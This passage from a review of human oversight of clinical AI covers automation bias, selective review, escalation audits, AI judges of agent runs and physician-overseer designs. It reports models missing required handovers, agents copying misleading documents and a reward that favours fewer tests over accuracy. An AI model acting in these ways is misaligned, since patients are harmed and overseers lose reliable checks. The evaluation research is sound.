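Deferring to the AI can even be reasonable. For example, suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, and the AI's errors are unrelated to the doctor's. If the AI is 96% accurate, as Schlicker and colleagues' participants believed, only the AI is right in 24% of cases (0.96 × 0.25) and only the doctor is right in 3% (0.04 × 0.75). The AI is then right in eight of nine disagreements, so the doctor should switch. If the AI is 50% accurate, the doctor is right in three of four disagreements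 and should keep their own answer.

A remedy that makes doctors hold on to their first opinion therefore raises accuracy only when the AI is less accurate than they are. When the AI is more accurate, the remedy preserves more wrong opinions than right ones. This may partly explain why physicians who judged first in Everett and colleagues' trial did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first. Spitzer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards.

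Ideally, doctors would keep their own verdict over the AI's only when they are right, and for that they need more to compare than the two verdicts. With a heart sound they have very little else, so if the AI calls it abnormal and the doctor heard nothing unusual, the doctor can only listen again or ask who is usually right. A written case gives the doctor more findings to check the AI's answer against. If the AI attributes the 58-year-old woman's chest pain to heartburn, and her doctor has already noted that it began suddenly and spread to her back, the doctor can see that heartburn does not explain those findings.

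Writing down a plan first could also help doctors notice actions the AI omitted. A doctor who has listed a second troponin test before opening the AI's plan is more likely to notice if the plan lacks one. That would address the most common failure in Chen and colleagues' replayed cases, but none of these experiments reports how often participants caught an omission.

### Warning lights and reminders of responsibility

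A nudge changes how the software presents a doctor's choices without restricting them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the earlier ChatGPT trial, tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomised 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

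The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel, to set expectations, and a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation below. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

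Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the nudge had no effect on the three with sound recommendations, it raised scores on the three with flawed ones by about 15 points. In the same team's earlier trial, which also had errors in three of six cases, flawed advice lowered scores by 14.0 points on average, so the nudge may recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

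The traffic light uses other AI models to check the first model's output and show the doctor where to look. This method is well suited to catching planted errors, because researchers wrote them into the text and the other models are not especially likely to share them. But the other models might share an error that ChatGPT made by itself, and the light might then be orange or green. A doctor who had learned to rely on the colours might check that recommendation less carefully than if it had no light. A new trial using the models' own mistakes would show how serious this problem is. The original trial also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

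Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested reminders about responsibility. All 96 physicians in their analysis diagnosed ten cases before seeing ChatGPT's answers, so the experiment tests the effect of adding reminders to cognitive forcing. One group read that the physician was fully responsible for the outcome, and another read that physicians and AI developers shared responsibility equally. A third group saw reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group saw no reminders.

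| Message about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Reminder when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians they carried the whole responsibility made no difference. Physicians with shared responsibility were less accurate, which could be chance, but their confidence matched their accuracy significantly worse than the control group's did. The reminder at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7).

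Liu and Wu interpret this as more careful checking. But physicians who got the timed reminder also agreed with the AI more often and changed their answers more often than the control group. ChatGPT's advice contained no planted errors, so the reminder may have led more of them to accept advice that was usually right. A reminder triggered by disagreement also cannot help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. In this experiment, the software moved straight to the next case whenever they agreed.

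### Two standards for successful oversight

Whether a remedy counts as successful depends on what it is compared with. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards: the physician and AI together must do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the physician alone. The experiments that report enough to judge compare as follows.

| Experiment | Better than the AI alone? | At least as good as the unaided physician? |
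|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues, AI 90% accurate | No (81%) | No shortfall reported |
| Schlicker and colleagues, AI 60% accurate or worse | Yes | No |
| Everett and colleagues, either order | No (82–85%, against 87%) | Yes (75% unaided) |
| Huang and colleagues, serial use | No (48–56%, against 57%) | Yes (about 35% unaided) |
| Xu and colleagues | No (about 33%, against 79%) | Yes (11.5% unaided) |
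| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | No | Yes |

With a good AI, physicians did better than they did unaided (the second standard) but worse than the AI alone (the first), and with a bad AI these results were reversed. Each standard is easy to meet in the situation where it matters least. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, one correct answer was enough to beat an AI that was always wrong. When an AI is much more accurate than the physicians, they can improve on their unaided work while still replacing many of its correct answers with wrong ones.

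A hospital that wants protection against both an overcautious reviewer and a failing AI has to require that physicians using AI do at least as well as unaided physicians or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate. No group average in the table meets that standard. A few of Huang and colleagues' physicians who had PULSE from the start scored slightly above PULSE alone, up to 62.2%, but the study did not measure how those physicians performed unaided. The nudge and the responsibility reminders can't be judged against either standard, because the published results don't include accuracy for the AI alone or for unaided physicians. Both remedies improved on AI advice without them, which is a less demanding comparison.

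Asking for a first opinion is useful whether or not the physician later changes course, because it leaves a record of the physician's unaided opinion, the AI's advice and the physician's final decision. Once the true diagnosis is known, a hospital can apply both standards to its own cases.

The record can also give early warning that an AI is malfunctioning. In the yes-or-no example, a doctor who is right 75% of the time would disagree with a 96% accurate AI in 27% of cases, but would disagree in 75% of cases if the AI were always wrong. Participants who judged first in the heart-sound experiment could have seen their disagreements increase this way, yet only three of the 24 mentioned a decline unprompted. Software can count disagreements even when a doctor is tired or has lost confidence. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers, who see many cases at once, may be better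 placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

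## Tests of sending only some outputs to a physician

Efforts to improve physicians' checking have had mixed results, so some researchers have tried giving them fewer cases to check. In selective review, software scores each AI output for how likely it is to be right. Outputs above a threshold (the accepted group) take effect without physician review, and physicians check the rest (the reviewed group). Some screening programmes already use such a rule to reduce human reading. A higher threshold makes the accepted group safer but gives physicians more outputs to review. The score is useful if most of the AI's errors end up in the reviewed group, where a physician still has to notice them.

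### Scoring the evidence with the diagnosis hidden

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested selective review with Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The model questions a simulated patient, requests findings and test results from a real patient's record, and submits a diagnosis. The system then asks the same model whether the evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis. This query includes the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging, but not the proposed diagnosis or its reasoning, because a persuasive argument could make insufficient evidence look adequate.

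The model has five options, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". It writes no answer. The software reads the probability that the model gives each option, after correcting for any preference the model shows when the query contains no clinical information. With p₁ to p₅ for the corrected probabilities, from the lowest level to the highest, the score is:

score = 0 × p₁ + 0.25 × p₂ + 0.5 × p₃ + 0.75 × p₄ + 1 × p₅

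A file with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the top three levels would score 0.875. Asking the model to write a number between 0 and 1 worked less well, because more than 60% of cases got either 0.95 or 1.0. A threshold meant to accept half the cases then falls within a large group of cases with the same score.

Because the diagnosis is hidden, the score can be high even when the model misreads good evidence. One run for a patient with gallstones scored 0.853, but the model wrongly diagnosed biliary colic. In four other runs with the same ultrasound findings, it correctly diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder.

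### What reviewing half the cases achieves

Qiu and colleagues' main test used 551 emergency cases from the Boston records in MIMIC-IV, covering seven common acute conditions. The model diagnosed 463 correctly and 88 incorrectly. When the system accepted the higher-scoring half, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were correct, and 96.6% of all errors went to review. Repeating each consultation five times and accepting the cases with the most consistent diagnoses was also 98.9% accurate, but took five times as much computation. Ranking cases by the probability the model gave to the words of its diagnosis was only 89.8% accurate.

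Of the 88 errors, 3 were in the accepted group and 85 in the reviewed group. The study involved no reviewing physicians, so any estimate of the effect on patients depends on an assumed catch rate. The table shows the share of cases that would stay wrong, assuming that physicians correct every error they catch and never override a correct output.

| Catch rate | No review | Random half reviewed | Lower-scoring half reviewed | Every case reviewed |
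|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| 50% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| 80% | 16.0% | 9.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% |

Reviewing the lower-scoring half of outputs catches almost as many errors as reviewing all of them. If physicians catch 50% of the errors they review, more than nine in ten of the remaining errors are ones they reviewed and missed, so a better score could hardly improve the result.

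False overrides, in which physicians change correct diagnoses to wrong ones, further strengthen the case for selective review. Reviewing the accepted half as well would catch one or two more errors, but physicians could also wrongly change some of its roughly 270 correct diagnoses. If physicians catch 50% of errors, this extra review does more harm than good once they wrongly change more than about 0.55% of correct diagnoses.

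The catch rate may be higher in the reviewed group, because errors make up 31% of it, compared with 16% of all cases, and people tend to find more of what they are looking for when it is common. But a low score means that the file contains too little evidence, so a physician who reads only the file lacks that evidence too and may have to question the patient again or order another test. Qiu and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the evidence and a warning but hiding the AI's diagnosis, to prevent automation bias. The physician then has to make a diagnosis from scratch, and the study did not measure how long that takes.

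Qiu and colleagues scored only the final diagnosis, although the model also prescribed drugs in most cases. In Chen and colleagues' replayed admissions, over half of the rated sequences with an acceptable diagnosis included a potentially unsafe decision. The 98.9% therefore doesn't show that the accepted patients would have received safe care.

### A second test with similar results

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for a different kind of agent, tested on 546 emergency admissions from the same Boston hospital. Instead of writing text, the agent gives every available option a probability at each step, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. At a confidence threshold of 0.70, it kept 49.3% of the cases and diagnosed 98.5% of those correctly. It sent the other cases to review, including 67 of its 71 errors.

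Much of this result depended on appendicitis, which was easy to diagnose. It accounted for 130 of the 269 accepted cases, and the agent diagnosed all 130 correctly. Among the other diseases, the agent accepted only 35% of cases, and 97.1% of the accepted diagnoses were correct. A hospital with a smaller share of appendicitis patients should therefore expect the same threshold to accept fewer cases, with lower accuracy.

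Because the agent records its confidence after every step, Bao and colleagues could trace each of the four accepted errors to a single imaging report that raised the agent's confidence from below 0.5 to above 0.7. When the researchers replaced the decisive results with normal findings, far fewer cases passed the threshold (4.2%), but 15.7% of the accepted diagnoses were wrong, a larger share than before.

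Another part of the study suggests that reviewers may make the same errors as the AI they check. The agent and three intensive-care clinicians predicted whether 72 patients would die within 90 days. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the agent got wrong. In 20 of the agent's 33 wrong predictions, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too. Death is harder to predict than appendicitis is to diagnose, so the overlap in errors may be smaller for diagnoses.

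### Testing the threshold before use

A threshold that worked on past cases may fail on new ones, so Qiu and colleagues propose a test that the AI must pass before a hospital lets it accept any case. The hospital collects calibration cases with known diagnoses, 300 in the main test, and decides in advance what share to accept. If the share is 50%, the 150th-best score becomes the threshold and stays fixed. Searching for the threshold that accepts the most cases while meeting the target gave worse results on new cases, because it fitted the threshold to chance features of the sample.

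The hospital then calculates a cautious estimate of accuracy in the accepted group, called the Wilson lower bound. If m is the number of accepted cases, p the share of them that were correct, and z = 1.645 for 95% confidence, then:

lower bound = [p + z²/2m − z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m)

The AI passes if the lower bound is at least 95%. With 150 accepted cases, it can make at most three errors, because three give a lower bound of 95.1% and four give 94.2%. If it makes none, the formula simplifies to m/(m + z²), and 52 accepted cases are enough. A target of 98% requires 133 error-free accepted cases, and a target of 99.9% requires about 2,700.

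If the AI fails the test, the system runs every consultation five times and repeats the test using the agreement between runs. If the AI fails again, every case goes to a physician.

A 95% target still allows one wrong diagnosis in every 20 accepted cases, and nobody would review those cases. A missed heart attack also counts the same as a missed bladder infection. Qiu and colleagues suggested that hospitals weight errors by harm when they set the target, but did not test this. When they raised the target to 98%, the system sent every emergency case to physicians in 85.5% of their simulated trials, because 300 calibration cases were rarely enough to prove that it met the target.

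### Where the method had to stop accepting cases

Qiu and colleagues tried the procedure on other groups of patients, randomly splitting each group 200 times into calibration cases and new cases. They set the target at 95% except for the mixed-specialty cases, where they lowered it to 90% because no setup could reach 95%.

| Cases | Correct among the higher-scoring half, one run | Trials in which every case went to physicians |
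|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions (551) | 98.9% | 1% |
| Four causes of acute abdominal pain (599) | 96.7% | 0.5% |
| Mixed specialties (274) | 55.5% | 100% |
| Liver cancer, full records (181) | 98.9% | 72% |
| Liver cancer, radiologists' conclusions removed | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Liver cancer, no imaging | 84.6% | 100% |

For abdominal pain, the model usually failed the test with a single run but passed when the most consistent answer from five runs was used. This helped because these patients' conditions resemble one another and the model's reading of borderline findings varied from run to run.

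Running the model five times did not help with the mixed-specialty cases. In 31 of 225 cases the model was wrong all five times, and in 23 of those it gave five different wrong diagnoses. One patient had tuberculosis of the central nervous system. In three runs the model found the positive tuberculosis test and still named another disease, and in the other two it never ordered the test. Larger models raised accuracy in the accepted half to 81.0% and 86.1%, both below the lower target.

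The liver cases failed for two reasons. With full records, accuracy was as high as in the emergency cases, but a calibration set of 120 cases gives only 60 accepted ones, and a single error among those 60 lowers the bound to 92.9%. A larger sample might have passed. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions or all the imaging, accuracy fell, and repeated runs gave the same wrong diagnosis. Even the high accuracy with full records is weak evidence of the model's judgement, because a simple search for cancer terms in the imaging reports was just as accurate overall.

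At most 3.5% of the time, the procedure approved a system that then missed its target. The tests used new cases drawn from the same group as the calibration cases. If a hospital's patients or records change, it has to test again, and until it does, errors in the accepted cases can rise without any physician seeing them.

### Choosing records by what clinicians have corrected before

Cases for physician review can be chosen by past corrections rather than by the model's confidence. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), all from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, tested this in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, using the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of drugs, GPT-5-mini decided whether the patient had started a new line of therapy or was continuing the old one. The decisions were for research, so no patient's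 treatment depended on them, and clinicians could review records in batches, unlike in an emergency department.

The method groups similar drug changes and counts how often clinicians have overturned the model's decisions in each group. If clinicians have reviewed n comparable decisions and overturned e of them, the estimated chance that a new one is wrong is:

chance of error = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

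Here π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians judge that kind of change. The result starts close to π and approaches the observed rate, e/n, as the number of reviews grows. The confidence for each patient is the product of the chances that each decision is right, and clinicians review the cases with the lowest confidence first. Their answers are also given to the model as examples.

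Oni and colleagues simulated this review using answers clinicians had already given. They measured what share of the cohort clinicians had to review to leave uncorrected errors in no more than 5% of all patients.

| How the next patients were chosen | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence stated by the model | 62.2% |
| Least support from past corrections | 44.6% |
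| Only patients known to have an error | 29.8% |

The model's confidence scores were a weak guide because it gave 96% of its decisions a score of at least 8 out of 10. Its errors were concentrated in a few situations. Changes involving a transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the errors, because the records often did not show whether doctors had planned the transplant from the start or turned to it after a relapse.

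In practice the saving would be smaller, because a team cannot know the true error in records it has not reviewed. It would have to stop reviewing when the estimated error reached 5%, which typically happened after review of 56% of patients. The 5% also covers the whole cohort, including reviewed patients, who count as correct. When the true error reached 5%, after review of 44.6% of patients, about 9% of the unreviewed patients still had an error. That would fail the 95% target that Qiu and colleagues set for accepted cases. After review of 56% of patients, the share of unreviewed patients with an error had fallen to about 5%.

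The simulation gave every reviewed patient the clinician's answer and assumed that answer was always right. Without review, about 30% of patients had an error, so reaching the 5% target meant correcting about 25 patients in every 100. If reviewers had missed a fifth of those errors, about 10% of patients would still have had one, twice the target. The reviewers' mistakes would also have entered the counts and examples that guide later decisions.

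### Whether a model knows when to ask or hand over

A hospital could let the AI decide when to hand a case to a physician, instead of relying on a separate score. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic cases, showing each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. In each of these 200 situations, the model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or hand the case to a clinician. The models were not told how much evidence was hidden.

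At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence available, the Qwen model asked for more in half the cases, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 2%. Whether a patient reaches a physician could therefore depend on which model the hospital bought.

Asking questions made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis but did not clearly make it more accurate. It diagnosed 67.6% of cases after a question it had chosen and 57.1% after a random one, a difference that could be due to chance. About a third of those diagnoses were wrong with either type of question.

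Yang and Wu also compared this setup with one in which Qwen could only diagnose or abstain. Adding the option to ask turned 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses into correct ones or handovers, but lost 43 of 105 correct diagnoses. Some of those 43 may have been sensible handovers, because the cases have no agreed answer for when a clinician should take over.

In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) defined when an agent should hand over. They wrote 400 short episodes of routine work, such as messages from patients and calls to a nurse. Some were straightforward, and others had missing, outdated or conflicting information, or a warning sign that arrived late. A single author set the correct answers, and no clinician reviewed them. The team tested five small models that anyone can download.

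The best model chose an acceptable action in 97% of the straightforward episodes but missed 32% of the required handovers overall. The worst model missed 97% of them. All the models had been told to look for warning signs and that a missed handover was worse than an unnecessary one. Several treated chest tightness on exertion in a 58-year-old smoker as a routine scheduling matter. In other cases, a model named the danger in its explanation but only asked for clarification. A rule based on the models' stated confidence did not help.

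Keyword rules that forced a handover cut the missed share to 12–24%, but they also caused unnecessary handovers in 7–17% of the other episodes. The rules matched only the exact phrases written into them, so they caught all 30 test phrases but none of the 30 rewordings, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". One rule also wrongly flagged "pharmacy, lot number" as a numb arm, because those words contain "arm" and "numb". Zheng and colleagues did not test the strongest current models, which may hand over more reliably.

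### Software that checks the AI

Another way to save physicians' time is to have software check the AI's steps first. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in correct runs of AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system, one error per run. Six language models acted as judges, deciding whether each run was safe. Ghafouri scored each judge by how much more often it flagged the faulty version of a run than the correct one, so a judge that flags everything scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1.

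Judges that read only the final answer scored about 0, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They scored 0.75 when given the agent's actions, the record system's responses and the agent's reasoning. Including the reasoning did not improve the overall score, and it made judges worse at noticing misreported values. This supports hiding the AI's reasoning from the checker, at least when the checker is another AI.

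A separate program checked each run against fixed rules, for example whether the agent had looked up a potassium value before ordering potassium. It caught different errors than the judges did.

| Planted error | Caught by the rules | Caught by most of the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
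| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Test value misreported | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% of the errors. This is far higher than physicians' catch rates in the experiments with wrong advice, but the tasks here were short and each error contradicted something in the record or the instructions. Ghafouri also selected the correct runs partly because they passed the rules, so the study cannot show how often the rules would flag a correct run.

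The judges' false alarms could create a lot of work. If 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real, compared with 63% if 5% of runs did. In the 1% case, a physician would receive three false warnings for each real one and might start to dismiss the warnings.

Errors that agents make by themselves were harder to stop. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave six agents synthetic paperwork tasks, such as preparing a patient's imaging history for a meeting of cancer specialists. In about half of the task versions, one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, one transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The software checked each entry before the agent could write it to the record.

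| Safeguard | Attempts with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, fixed rules and an AI checker | 13.2% |

The effect of the rules alone could be due to chance, but the rules and the AI checker together clearly reduced errors. Even so, 17.4% of the attempts with misleading information ended in a high-severity error. The agents opened the misleading document just as often when they got the task right, so most of these errors came from relying on it rather than overlooking it. Rules can confirm that a cited letter exists and belongs to the right patient, but not that it is correct. Using a larger model as the checker did not help in the two agents the researchers tried it with.

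About two-thirds of the blocked entries were sound, which amounts to roughly 12 needless blocks for each attempt in which the checker prevented a high-severity error. In this study the agent revised the blocked entries itself, but if each block went to a radiologist, the reviews could take up much of the time the checker was meant to save.

Eminovic and colleagues conclude that people should review the statements that software cannot verify. They suggest flagging entries that conflict with another source and having a person confirm each task before the agent closes it. All the high-severity errors arose when the agent wrote its document or reported the task complete, not while it gathered information. A radiologist could therefore check at those two points, but would have to open the original report to notice, for example, that a letter names the wrong lung.

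## Simulated consultations that assign fixed steps to the physician

Selective review means deciding case by case whether a physician checks the AI's work. A hospital could instead assign the physician the same steps in every case. Researchers have tried this in simulated consultations and replayed records, dividing the work in different ways. In one design, the AI questions the patient and a physician approves everything that follows. In another, the AI directs the case, and the physician only examines the patient and carries out tests. A third limits the AI to a fixed list of actions and records how it chose among them, so a physician could approve or reject each order.

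### A physician who approves the AI's diagnosis and plan

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested the first design in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using g-AMIE, a restricted version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. g-AMIE questions the patient by text chat but is not allowed to give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient. A second AI component checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice.

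After the chat, g-AMIE writes a note with four parts: what the patient reported, any measurements and test results, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician, the overseer, then reviews the transcript, note and message side by side on a screen that the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. The overseer can edit the note and the message, then either approves the message or requests a follow-up consultation. This design requires approval before action, but the overseer does not have to be present during the chat.

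Live supervision takes much more of a doctor's time. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE questioned 100 real patients before their clinic visits while a physician watched every chat and could stop it. The supervisors stopped no chats and commented in three. The clinicians who later saw the patients received the transcript and a summary, but in 16 of 60 survey responses they reported that they had had no chance to read either. g-AMIE's design partly prevents this because the message waits for a signature, although someone could sign without reading the transcript.

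### How the overseers decided

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, which the researchers chose to be fairly difficult so that oversight would matter. Each scenario ran three times: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career physicians, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who treat patients under varying degrees of physician supervision. Like g-AMIE, both human groups could not give advice and had to write the same kinds of notes and messages. The 20 overseers had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know who had taken the history. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

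| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| "Red flag" symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Overseer approved the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters found the overseer's decision appropriate | 50.0% | 28.3% | 40.0% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

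In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Google's own summary of the study, Stutz and Harris (2025) warn against concluding that g-AMIE is better than clinicians. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and usually give advice as they go, and those in the study had not been trained to work under the ban on giving advice. The overseers' results are more useful here because they show what experienced doctors do with an AI's complete draft.

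Red flags are symptoms that suggest a dangerous cause, and each scenario listed ten. A good clinician would not ask about all of them, but any that g-AMIE did not ask about were missing from both the transcript and the note. The overseer could get the missing information only by requesting a follow-up consultation, which happened in four of the 60 cases.

The overseers signed off the other 56 messages. The raters thought the overseer had made an appropriate decision in only 30 cases. In 26, they thought the overseer had not edited the message properly, and in four they had too little information to decide. So at least 26 of the 56 approvals followed a decision the raters considered wrong. Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors, which was large when clinicians rated the replayed cases of Chen and colleagues. Even so, a hospital that reported a 93% approval rate as evidence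 of the AI's quality would greatly overstate that quality.

### Whether the edits helped

The overseers saw a clinically significant reason to edit g-AMIE's plan in half of the scenarios, often to add a test or advise more urgent care. They also shortened its long notes.

These edits did not reliably improve g-AMIE's work. The raters found the diagnoses better after editing in four scenarios, worse in 13 and no different in 43. If edits were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. In the plans, edits tended to worsen the choice of tests but improve the follow-up.

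Some of the 13 were presumably false overrides, but Vedadi and colleagues suggest that chance may also have lowered the ratings. g-AMIE's unedited diagnoses had high ratings, and a high rating that is partly luck tends to fall the second time, whatever the overseer did. Asking the raters to score some unedited notes twice would have shown how large a fall to expect from chance alone. The overseers may also have been editing for purposes other than quality of care, which is what the raters judged. In interviews, the overseers described writing for the patient, for other clinicians and for billing at the same time.

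The overseers were better at correcting notes that misstated what the patient had said. g-AMIE's notes sometimes contained such errors, about as often as the human groups' notes did. In one case, g-AMIE left out pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected these mistakes, which they could find by comparing the note with the transcript beside it. They could not find omitted actions, the most common unsafe decisions in the replayed cases, this way because the note contained nothing to compare. Raters found that several plans from g-AMIE and both human groups failed to send the patient for more urgent care when the scenario required it.

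### Time and mental effort

Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The figure for full consultations comes from an earlier AMIE study with different physicians. Typing is slower than speaking, so the saving over a spoken visit could be smaller. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than those of the human groups, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

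The seven overseers interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding. They also found the choice between sending the message and requesting a follow-up too narrow, and wanted to be able to phone the patient, schedule a test or call an ambulance. They said they would always need to check certain red flags directly themselves. Having those options on the screen might have changed their decisions, and so might training, since they had received only general instructions.

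Google has since moved on to live audio and video. *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) describes a design in which one AI component talks to the patient while another checks that the first stays within safe limits. In 20 simulated scenarios, physicians still did better overall than the AI, particularly at identifying red flags and guiding physical examinations.

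### A physician who carries out the AI's requests

In *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which the model directs the diagnosis and the physician assists. DxDirector-7B, a small language model, starts from a vague complaint, such as "my chest hurts", and works through the case in numbered steps. At each step it writes a question and labels it as a task for itself or for a physician. The model answers questions of medical knowledge and inference. The physician does the tasks that software cannot do, such as an examination, a blood test or a scan, and enters the result. The model determines when it has enough information for a diagnosis.

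The researchers trained it to ask for as little help as possible. With γ for the number of requests to the physician in a case, the reward is:

reward = 10/γ if the final answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

A correct answer after two requests earned a score of 5, and one after five requests earned 2. At each step in training, the model generated three possible continuations. The researchers scored each continuation by the answer it eventually led to, then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one in every pair.

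This training can favour asking for less information even when asking for more would give better diagnoses. Suppose that in 100 similar cases, one approach requests two tests and is right 60 times, while another requests four tests and is right 90 times. The first scores higher in all 60 cases it gets right, even when the second is also right, so the second can score higher in at most 40. The model would tend to learn the first approach, although that approach is wrong four times as often. The formula also does not reward ruling out a dangerous disease. If the 58-year-old woman is having a heart attack, a scan that excludes an aortic tear only lowers the reward for the correct diagnosis.

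DxDirector-7B made about three requests per case, compared with four to eight for general commercial models and nearly ten for some medical ones. The other models had instructions for the task but were not trained for it. The count is also a crude measure of workload, because a temperature reading and an MRI scan each count as one request.

Xu and colleagues report that 97–98% of the requests were useful. No physician judged the requests, and one counted as useful if the item appeared in the published case report. The percentage measures how rarely the model asked for something superfluous but not how often it failed to request a test the patient needed, so a model that asked for one obvious test and then guessed would score 100%.

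The final diagnosis was correct in 36.2% of rare-disease cases, 38.4% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 63.5% of 1,500 cases from a broader hospital benchmark. These rates were higher than those of GPT-4o, o3-mini and the other models in the comparison, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Even in the easiest set, more than a third of the diagnoses were wrong, and the design has no step for a physician to question the diagnosis.

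### Performing a step and checking it

In these tests, GPT-4o simulated the physician working with DxDirector-7B by looking up each requested finding in the case file. The simulation therefore excluded poor examinations, hours-long waits for scans and objections to requests that made no sense.

The researchers also replayed 160 admissions to a leading Chinese hospital, again with AI agents playing the patient and the doctor. Specialists supplied their own diagnoses, but two language models decided whether DxDirector-7B's diagnosis could replace the specialist's. They accepted it in 75% of cardiology cases and in fewer than half of dermatology and general surgery cases. The nine departments averaged only about 18 cases each, so a single case could change a department's acceptance rate by five or six percentage points.

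Even a real physician in this role would not be checking the AI's reasoning. A doctor who measures troponin on request can vouch for the value, but the AI alone chooses the test, interprets the result and decides whether to repeat it. Of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues describe, the physician does only part of acquiring information, while the AI does the analysis and makes the decision. g-AMIE divides these stages in nearly the opposite way.

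Being in the room gives the performer one advantage over g-AMIE's overseer. While recording the ECG, the doctor may notice that the woman is pale and sweating, or hear her mention that the pain goes through to her back. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person adds most when they know things the AI doesn't. But the simulated physician only answered requests, so the tests cannot show what would happen if a doctor volunteered a finding or challenged the diagnosis.

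### Recording who did which step

DxDirector-7B's final diagnosis refers back to the numbered steps, so a reader can see which steps came from the AI and which from the physician. A search program attaches a passage from the medical literature to the AI's steps. The program chooses the passage that best matches the step's question, so the passage may be relevant without supporting the answer.

To test whether such a record helps to assign responsibility, Xu and colleagues took 1,500 cases that all the models had diagnosed correctly. They had another model insert false statements into the AI's steps, the physician's steps or both, then asked GPT-4o who was at fault. With the other models' records, GPT-4o recognised 78–81% of the cases in which the physician was at fault but only 49–53% of those in which the AI was. With DxDirector-7B's labelled steps, it recognised more of both, at similar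 rates. Without clear labels, an investigation may tend to blame the physician for the AI's mistakes, which matters under any liability law.

But all of the planted errors were false statements in existing steps. If the AI never requests a needed scan, there is no step to label and the record will look complete. The labels also don't show who could have prevented an error. If a physician did everything the AI asked and the diagnosis was still wrong, the record would show no fault by the physician.

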